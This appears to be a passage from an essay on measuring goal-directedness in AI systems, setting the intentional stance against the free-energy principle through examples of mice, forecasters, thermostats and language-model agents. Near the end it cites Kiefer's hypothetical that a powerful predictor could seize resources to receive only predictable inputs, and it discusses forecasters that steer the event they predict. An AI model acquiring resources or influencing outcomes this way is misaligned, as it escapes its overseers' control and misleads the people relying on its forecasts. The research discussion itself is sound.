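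Their example is a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a given level of success, the most random policy chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the move's utility and β measures the mouse's competence. Setting β = ln 2 predicts the mouse best, giving the two moves weights of 2 and ½, or probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats.

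A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. One that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.49, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores only 0.02. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because reliable failure also counts as evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such scores a minus sign.

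Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score. If we don't know the goal, we can search through many possible goals and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a target area without falling off a cliff. As the target grew from one square to four, the score of a perfect agent for the stated goal fell from 37.8 nats to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The highest score over all goals stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest target squares, which looked like pursuit of those squares alone.

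### Scores for forecasters

The same measure separates two things people might mean by saying that a predictor optimises. Suppose a weather forecaster gives the probability of a storm in steps of ten percentage points, from 0% to 100%. There are eleven possible forecasts, so the highest possible score on the measure is ln 11, or 2.40 nats. The true probability is 80% when the barometer is low and 20% when it is high, and the forecaster always reports the true probability.

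If we attribute to the forecaster the goal of causing storms, it scores zero. There are equally many storms however it forecasts, so assuming this goal predicts its forecasts no better than picking one of the eleven figures at random. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. But if we attribute to the forecaster the goal of a low squared error, it scores the full 2.40, because there is exactly one best figure for each barometer reading and the forecaster always gives it.

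The claim that a model optimises is incomplete until we say what quantity it optimises. A weather-forecasting model optimises the match between its forecasts and the weather, and it can do that only by changing the forecasts, so a high accuracy score is no evidence that it steers the weather.

A forecaster that influences the event it predicts is a harder case. In an earlier example, an event happened with probability 0.2 + 0.6p after a forecast of p. The only honest forecast was 50%, but forecasts of 0% and 100% had the lowest expected squared error. We can score forecasters that always give the same forecast in this example.

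| Forecaster | Score for making the event happen | Score for low squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster without influence | 0 | 2.40 |
| Influential, always forecasts 100% | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Influential, always forecasts 50% | 0 | 2.40, but for getting the worst possible error |

The forecaster that always says 100% may have been choosing its forecasts only to minimise squared error. It still scores higher for the goal of making the event happen than for the goal of low error. A forecast of 0% would have achieved the same error, so the low-error goal predicts 100% only half the time. The honest forecaster scores zero both for making the event happen and for preventing it, even though its forecasts affect the event.

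That score is zero only because 50% is in the middle of the range. In the bank example, a forecaster that only corrects its errors can settle at a 10% chance of a run. If it chooses from the same eleven figures, it scores about 1.36 nats for the goal of preventing a run, although it doesn't favour either result. We could expose the mistake by changing how depositors react. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the conditions tested, and suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

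The choice of quantity matters even more for a language model. Text made of the most probable words got a high but uninformative score on Yudkowsky's measure, and the same can happen here. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on its own text. It would be more useful to score the model on something the text affects, such as what readers believe. But computing the score requires trying out other ways of behaving in the same environment, which is difficult when the environment contains people.

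### Every deterministic behaviour fits some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider any system that receives inputs and produces outputs in steps. An observer attributes to the system beliefs about its environment and the goal of achieving some success at least once. The attribution is permissible if the system behaves optimally for that environment and goal. They prove that a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour for some environment and goal if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that the system's inputs and past outputs fully determine its next output.

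The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs a suitable environment for any such system. For example, suppose a program prints 7 whatever it receives. We attribute to it the belief that each step brings a 75% chance of success, but that there are no further chances once it prints anything other than 7. Always printing 7 is then the only behaviour that makes eventual success certain. A program that first prints something else at the first step has a 75% chance of success, and one that first does so at the second step has a 15/16 chance, or about 94%.

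Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better.

Every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, because the goal can be defined as the system's whole behaviour. This construction is trivial, but it applies even to bricks and lookup tables, so being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to attempts to identify agents by their behaviour, and they name Orseau and colleagues' method as an example.

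I think that method survives, at least in part. Orseau and colleagues test whether a goal from a given list predicts the behaviour better than a rule from inputs to outputs, not just whether some goal fits. We can't describe the goal in the proof without first describing everything the system does, so it doesn't shorten the description, and by Dennett's standard in "Real Patterns" it adds no new pattern. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality by choosing target variables that exclude the system's own outputs. Both methods need someone to limit which goals count, and the theorem shows why that limit is necessary.

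McGregor and colleagues accept that few of the permissible attributions are useful. They suspect that the remedy lies in bounded rationality, which means judging a system against others with the same limits on memory or computation. In their example, an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits needs to take the second one but can't remember passing any. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses them all. The only optimal strategy for a driver without memory is to turn off at each exit with probability ½, which succeeds a quarter of the time (½ × ½).

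Limits on memory change which behaviours a goal can pick out, but they don't remove the trivial goals. A program that is better than every possible rival at printing 7 forever is also better than every rival with a small memory. To exclude those goals, we would also have to limit the attributed beliefs and goals, for example by requiring them to be simple. McGregor and colleagues say they have only made a start on this.

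Their framework also shows that attributed beliefs needn't be good forecasts. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first step leads to room X with probability 0.9 and otherwise to room Y, and reaching X counts as a success. The system can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The best choice is therefore B, so the system acts as if it were certain to be in Y, although it is probably in X.

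### Whether the measures are objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are variations on the mouse. They say that if the grid contains no cheese, walking at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so any agent counts as directed towards anything outside its influence. But the measure gives a score of zero here, as MacDermott and colleagues' result about influence requires. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, and reply that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because they all score zero, which seems right for a goal the mouse can't affect. Their stone that craves cheese but can't move also scores zero, for the same reason.

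In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. The score is zero because every choice has the same expected utility, so we can predict only random choice from the goal. This is true even if we draw an arrow from the mouse's moves to the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think instead that the verdict depends on whether we say that the mouse "affects" the outcome.

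The example with two mice is a better objection. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the measure requires a diagram without loops. Letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move would remove the loop, but a clever mouse may move away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing. Methods for handling this kind of reasoning quickly come to require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. A forecaster whose readers try to anticipate its forecasts would raise the same difficulty.

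Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest point is that behaviour doesn't settle how precisely to state a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same moves in the original grid. Swapping the cheese for bread would test some of the differences, but a finer distinction would always remain. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't a property of the system alone.

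MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, since they describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as an answer to the worry, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated goals. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. However, nobody has rules for converting between choices of goals and variables like the exact rules physicists have for converting between frames. A score of zero for one goal therefore doesn't rule out a high score for an untested goal.

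### Evidence from inside the network

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines goal-directedness as a ratio. The numerator is the probability of getting a behaviour by choosing a reward at random and then acting almost optimally for it. The denominator is the probability of getting the same behaviour by choosing actions at random.

For example, suppose someone in room 1 can stay there or go to room 2, and from room 2 can stay or move on to room 3 or 4, which have no way out. Each room has a random daily reward, so each is equally likely to be the best. A patient reward-seeker will leave room 1 three times out of four, and a random chooser half the time. The ratio of the reward-seeker's probability to the random chooser's is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, for leaving and 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, for staying. In Xu and Rivera's experiments with random environments of ten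 states, the most useful clue for telling reward-seekers from random choosers was whether a system stayed where it was.

They estimate the ratio with a classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both kinds of system and gives a probability of 0.8 that a system is a reward-seeker, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. They also compare systems trained on sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states, with systems trained on rewards for many states, because they expect sparse rewards to require more planning ahead.

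To apply this to language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in a text and others from one random token per text. A classifier learned to tell them apart by their activations. On copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems, it still rated those trained on one token as the most "sparse", then those trained on ten, then those trained on all of them. The type of training therefore leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, but this doesn't show that the trace has anything to do with goals, because a model trained on one random token per text is still only learning to predict text.

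Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights, using up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A second network classified them by task from their weights and did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise. But the probe used raw weights, not activations, and they accept that the result may be due to their choice of probe. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for yellow things may be directed towards cheese without representing cheese.

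### Measurements on language models

The intentional stance is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the prompt easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. We may then be predicting the character's behaviour rather than the model's.

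*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do in decision problems. It finds that the probabilities models state in words measure their beliefs fairly well, especially for highly capable models. This supports using the intentional stance to attribute beliefs, at least in simple decisions, but a model can have stable beliefs about a problem without having a goal of its own.

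Measuring goals also requires separating a lack of ability from a lack of effort. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues tried to do this by estimating what a language model was able to do and then measuring how far it used those abilities on a task. They found that goal-directedness in this sense was distinct from performance.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key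 first.

The model also moved towards keys that had no use. With no door in the grid, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square predicts most of its moves, but assuming that it does what players in such games usually do would also explain why it picks up useless keys. The second explanation is closer to prediction than to pursuit of a goal.

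The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly and placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would be right on a slightly different grid by chance. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 83% on the reconstruction. The reconstruction did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move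 to count as right.

To test for plans, the researchers used another probe to predict the model's moves from its activations. The probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next five moves all correct 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, so the activations contain some information about later moves. In a preliminary test, however, patching a single layer in the places where the probes had found this information did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered.

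## The free-energy principle and the intentional stance compared

In the free-energy principle, a system's internal states encode beliefs, while in the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs to the system to explain its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues draw this contrast when they compare the principle with their formal version of the stance. They add that people who work on the principle usually look for a single privileged set of beliefs about the system's actual or typical surroundings. McGregor and colleagues consider every set of beliefs that fits the behaviour, including beliefs about a world quite unlike the real one. Probing a language model's activations for a map of its surroundings is closer to the free-energy principle than to the intentional stance, because it looks for beliefs in the model's internal states.

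| Point of comparison | Free-energy principle | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|
| What we look at | Internal states and their boundary | Outward behaviour |
| Beliefs we may attribute | One privileged set, about the actual surroundings | Many sets, some about surroundings that don't exist |
| Goals | Part of the prior | Desires, separate from beliefs |
| What limits coverage | Mathematical assumptions | Whether the attribution helps us predict |
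| What is really in the system | Disputed, from a useful fiction to real inference | A pattern in what the system does |

An observer who looks only at behaviour still needs to know a lot. McGregor and colleagues assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. To apply the free-energy principle, we need to know how the system and its surroundings change together, and nobody has either kind of knowledge about a brain.

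As Wentworth's translation showed, writing preferences as probabilities loses no information about them. But putting preferences in a prior makes it harder to describe a system that wants what it doesn't expect. Dennett avoids this problem by treating beliefs and desires separately. The formal version of the intentional stance by McGregor and colleagues separates them less cleanly, because the environment they attribute to a system includes the signal that marks success. An observer who changes the attributed goal therefore changes the attributed environment too.

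Both approaches also apply to too many systems. Baltieri listed the demanding conditions that the free-energy principle required in early 2021, including a unique steady state, sparse coupling and a map between the most likely internal and external states. But López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object in *A Matter of Time* that pendulums, power grids and candles may all have steady-state descriptions, so such descriptions can't by themselves identify the systems that produce their own boundaries. The intentional stance has a similar problem because every deterministic system behaves optimally for some goal. Dennett's remedy is to take the stance only where it is useful, and McGregor and colleagues say that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another.

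Behaviour also cannot settle the exact form of a belief. In the paper's example, someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The framework treats these as one belief because they describe the same jar. How someone represents the number might affect their delays or errors, which the framework doesn't model.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

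Some of the same researchers have developed an approach that lies between the two. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) asked when an observer can read a machine's internal states as Bayesian beliefs. The observer supplies a model of how some hidden state changes and produces the machine's inputs, and assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state is the correct Bayesian update of the old one. If the input had zero probability under the old belief, any new belief is acceptable.

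One of their examples is a machine that adds 1 for one kind of input and subtracts 1 for the other. If we treat the inputs as heads and tails, we can interpret the machine as working out whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds by 3, so a total of 2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% belief that the coin favours heads. If a machine instead keeps separate counts of heads and tails, we can interpret it in the same way or as estimating a bias that could have any value. Nothing in the machine's dynamics makes either interpretation the correct one.

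The beliefs attributed to the machine needn't be true. If someone types in alternating heads and tails, there is no coin, but the interpretation is still consistent because it depends only on how the machine responds to inputs. For the same reason, the interpretation doesn't need the free-energy principle's assumption of a steady state.

McGregor and colleagues later described the conditions for a consistent interpretation as relatively weak. That is true if we count trivial interpretations, which assign the same belief to every internal state and exist for every machine. But the 2021 paper proves that interpretations in which beliefs differ between states require some transitions to be impossible, at least in machines with finitely many states. If noise can move such a machine from any state to any other, whatever the input, it has only trivial interpretations.

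Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of a problem in which an agent acts to earn rewards without seeing the full state of its world. We can interpret a machine as solving one if its states update like Bayesian beliefs and each state produces the best action for the belief assigned to it. The reward is part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes it. The goal is therefore separate from the beliefs, unlike in the free-energy principle.

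Biehl and Virgo test whether an interpretation fits a system's physical dynamics, whereas Dennett asks whether it improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo's test requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, so it excludes the approximate inference that the free-energy principle allows. But it puts few limits on what an interpretation can assume about the world. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the hidden state, so we might consistently describe a weather computer as if it controlled the weather.

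### A thermostat with two internal states

Suppose a thermostat has only two internal states, "on" and "off", and the heater runs when the state is "on". Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is running and cools by one degree if it isn't, except that in 10% of minutes sunshine or a draught moves the temperature one degree the other way. The thermostat then reads the temperature and switches to "on" if it is below 20 degrees, or to "off" if it is 20 or above.

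The free-energy derivation needs smoothly varying states, so we use a discrete counterpart. In the long run the room spends 44% of its time at 19 degrees and 44% at 20. Each degree further away is nine times rarer, which gives 5% each at 18 and 21. When the thermostat is on, the room is at 19 degrees 89% of the time, at 18 degrees 10% of the time and colder for the remaining 1%. We attribute that distribution to the "on" state as its belief. The "off" state has the mirror image, peaking at 20. The prior, which also serves as the goal, is the room's whole long-run distribution. At 22 degrees the surprisal is 7.5 bits, and we can predict that it will fall by about 2.5 bits on average in the next minute.

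This belief is right on average but fails the 2021 test. The temperature must be exactly 19 when the heater has just come on, but it is 19 only 44% of the time when the heater has stayed on after another cold reading. The thermostat is in the same state in both cases, whereas a Bayesian reasoner with a correct model of the room would distinguish them.

Simpler beliefs pass, such as when "on" means certainty that the room is below 20 degrees and "off" means certainty that it isn't. We can also attribute doubts about the sensor, using the earlier figures for a thermometer that reads "high" 90% of the time in a warm room and 20% of the time in a cold one. If the thermostat believes that the room is warm in 80% of minutes, independently of the minute before, then "off" can mean a 95% belief that the room is warm and "on" a 33% belief. But if it believes that the room never changes, a second high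 reading should raise its confidence from 95% to 99%. The thermostat has no third state to represent the higher confidence, so this interpretation fails.

To apply the intentional stance, suppose that "on" means certainty that the room is cold. We attribute to the thermostat a reward of 1 for each warm minute and a penalty of 0.2 for each minute of heating. We also attribute the belief that heating raises the chance of warmth in the next minute from 10% to 90% in a cold room, and from 90% to 100% in a warm one. Heating then increases the expected reward only when the room is cold, which is when the thermostat heats. But a penalty of 0.3 or 0.7 would produce the same behaviour.

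We could also swap "warm" and "cold" throughout the description. The thermostat would then believe that the room is hot whenever it turns the heater on, that it is running an air conditioner, and that a cool room is desirable. This description is absurd, but it is as consistent as the ordinary one. The free-energy principle rules it out by requiring beliefs to match the actual room.

| | Free-energy principle | Intentional stance, ordinary attribution |
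|---|---|---|
| Belief when on | 89% for 19 degrees, 10% for 18 | The room is cold, and the heater will warm it |
| Belief when off | 89% for 20 degrees, 10% for 21 | The room is warm enough |
| Goal | The room's long-run temperatures | A warm room at little cost |
| Prediction at 22 degrees | The room will probably cool to 21 | The heater will stay off |
| After an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler | We have to work out a new steady state, and cold becomes the goal | The thermostat will keep switching as before and fail |

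The two descriptions differ in the last row. With a cooler attached, a cold reading makes the thermostat cool the room further, until it is as cold as the cooler can make it. From the intentional stance, we can say that the thermostat has made a mistake. We can't say this in the free-energy description, because it takes both the belief and the goal from whatever happens in the long run.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses changes of this kind. A thermostat controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding after someone rearranged those mechanisms would need a world model to track what each one does. A theorem by Richens and Everitt makes this precise. If we know what such an agent wants, we can also recover its beliefs from its choices. Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible, and thinks that one drug cures 60% of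 all patients and another cures 90% of mild cases. The doctor switches to the second drug once more than half of the patients have mild cases. The two drugs must seem equally good to the doctor when exactly half of the cases are mild, so the doctor must think that the second drug cures 30% of severe cases (.5 × .9 + .5 × .3 = .6). Watching a system in many different conditions therefore reduces the number of attributions that fit its behaviour.

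### Regulators and internal models

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their theorem proved less, and researchers in artificial life have since built many devices that do their jobs with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version, in which an observer can interpret every good regulator as *having* a model. In this theorem, a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. The interpretation may also let the regulator forget, keeping more possibilities open than the evidence requires.

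Suppose we want our thermostat to keep a room between 18 and 21 degrees, and there is no sunshine or draught. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, its temperature alternates between 19 and 20 forever. We can attribute the belief "exactly 19" to the "on" state and "exactly 20" to the "off" state. We can also attribute the wider beliefs "18 to 20" to "on" and "19 to 21" to "off". If the heater is on and the temperature is between 18 and 20, it will next be between 19 and 21. A warm reading narrows this to 20 or 21, which falls within the wider belief for "off". Both attributions update consistently, and under both the thermostat always believes the temperature is acceptable.

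The theorem has no further assumptions, so it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, to which we attribute the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. They think the important difference is how closely a system's internal states and its surroundings depend on each other, but they don't yet have a way to measure this. Showing that a predictor "has a model" in this sense is therefore no evidence that it optimises anything.

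*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the same idea to control engineering. Theorems in that field show that, under certain assumptions, a controller that fully cancels a disturbance contains a model of whatever produces it. For example, a greenhouse heater might run on a timer synchronised with the cold nights. Once the temperature stops varying, the controller gets no new information from the greenhouse and runs on its timer alone. The paper proves that a model of this kind can always be interpreted as Bayesian filtering, but the interpretation is very simple. The attributed beliefs change over time without using any observations, and beliefs for different internal states never overlap. The result doesn't cover the thermostat's wider beliefs, which overlap because both include 19 and 20 degrees.

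### The language model in both frameworks

To apply the free-energy principle to a language model, we first have to decide what the system is. A network with fixed weights that processes one prompt and stops has no long-run behaviour, so the natural choice is the network together with the text it writes and rereads. If a model left to continue its own text ends up repeating one phrase, repetition is its least surprising state, and therefore its goal in the principle's sense. Someone taking the intentional stance would more naturally say that the model has stopped doing anything purposeful.

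The two approaches also attribute different beliefs. Suppose a user asks for a story set on a planet with two suns, and the model gives every character two shadows. Under the intentional stance, we might say the model believes the planet exists, or believes the user wants fiction. The free-energy principle requires a belief about what produced the prompt, which was a person asking for a story. We could test which attribution predicts better by interrupting with a question about the real solar system. If the model kept mentioning two suns, its answer would fit the belief that the planet exists.

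Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, raises the more worrying possibility that a powerful next-token predictor that takes its own outputs into account could in theory learn to gain control of resources so that it received only predictable inputs. Kiefer wryly notes in a footnote that this is called active inference. We could look for this tendency by letting a model choose which of two files to read while it fixes a bug: a repetitive log it can predict almost perfectly, or an unfamiliar error report that it needs. A model trying to keep its surprisal low would open the log, while one trying to fix the bug would open the report. Opening the report wouldn't be evidence against expected free energy, which favours actions that gain information. Nor would it show that the model has a goal, because people fixing bugs usually read error reports and the model may only be continuing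 that pattern.

We can also check how well a model's actions fit its internal beliefs, which resembles a graded version of Biehl and Virgo's test. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports such a check on 3,194 decisions. The researchers decoded beliefs about the current state from the model's activations, estimated how much the model valued each outcome, and measured how far each action fell short of the best one. The average shortfall was 0.681 before the model reasoned and 0.582 afterwards. The part due to actions that didn't fit the decoded beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the rest, due to uncertainty about the state, rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

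So reasoning made the model act more consistently with its beliefs, although it became less certain of them. Before reasoning, the decoded beliefs were very definite, but the actions often didn't fit them. An observer using only the activations would then have attributed different beliefs to the model than one using only its behaviour. The result depends on the accuracy of the probes and the estimated values. In states that the probes hadn't seen during training, the gap between beliefs and actions fell by less, from 0.316 to 0.199.

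### The forecaster in both frameworks

In the earlier forecasting example, an event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6p after a forecast of p. If a forecaster always forecasts 100%, the event happens 80% of the time. The free-energy principle treats the usual outcome as the expected one, which makes the event part of the forecaster's goal. Under the intentional stance, the forecaster may want the event, or it may want only a low squared error, which a forecast of 100% also achieves.

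We can distinguish these by reversing the public's reaction, so that the event happens with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecaster optimising for the event should then forecast 0%, while one optimising for low error should forecast 50%, which minimises its expected squared error.

| Forecaster | Forecast when the public follows it | Forecast when the public does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects its past errors | 50% | 50% |
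| Chooses the lowest expected squared error | 0% or 100% | 50% |
| Wants the event | 100% | 0% |

The free-energy principle's long-run description fits every row of the table, but only after the forecaster has settled down. For the low-error forecaster, we would also have to change the goal we attribute to it when the public changed. Someone using active inference could do better by fixing a prior preference for the event in advance. That would predict the bottom row but be wrong about the other two forecasters.

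The forecaster that corrects its errors shows why it can be useful to attribute false beliefs. It behaves like someone who wants to be accurate and thinks that nobody reads the forecasts. Someone with that aim and that belief would do best to match the observed frequency. The belief is false, since the public does react, so it couldn't be the privileged belief of the free-energy principle. Yet by attributing it to the forecaster, we can correctly predict where the forecaster will end up in both conditions.

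### Is the principle the intentional stance in mathematical form?

There is a reasonable case that the free-energy principle is a version of the intentional stance. Both let us describe a thermostat in terms of beliefs without finding a calculation inside it, and many supporters of the principle say only that things look as if they infer. The mathematics is similar too. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor found in the free-energy literature most of what they needed for an interpretation, including a rule that assigns each internal state a Gaussian distribution over external states. The 2025 regulator theorem grew partly out of an attempt to remove the technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 derivation, and Baltieri has called the internal model principle a "mini" version of the free-energy principle. But Virgo and colleagues say they don't know whether there is a precise relation between their theorem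 and the free-energy principle, and nobody has yet written down a consistency condition that the principle's beliefs satisfy.

One of the differences may also be temporary. Biehl and Virgo mention a 2022 comment by Parr that uses a setting closer to the original principle and doesn't require the attributed model to match the actual environment. If that approach works in general, a free-energy description could include mistaken beliefs.

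The main argument against the claim is that the intentional stance is meant to be a shortcut. Dennett wanted to predict a chess computer's move without tracing its circuits. In our example, however, we had to work out the room's long-run behaviour before we could use the free-energy principle to attribute any beliefs or goals to the thermostat, and by then we could already predict the temperature. The stance also assumes that a system rationally chooses the best action, but the basic principle contains no options to choose from.

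Some supporters of the principle would reject the claim too. Kiefer argues that real desires depend on a system's physics. On this view, random physical fluctuations help to drive action in living things, but digital chips filter them out, so even a simulated agent that minimises free energy has no motives of its own. Kiefer also says we can't assume the intentional stance is useful for AI systems that merely appear to share our values. If Kiefer is right, two systems could behave identically even though only one of them wants anything, which Dennett would deny.

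The claim is more plausible for active inference models of agents. The modeller gives the agent beliefs and a prior preference, and predicts that it will choose the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Dennett's observer does much the same, but without this particular formula for what counts as rational. The modeller can get the preference wrong, and the agent can have false beliefs and fail. But these models don't follow from the free-energy principle, and the agent in them has a goal.
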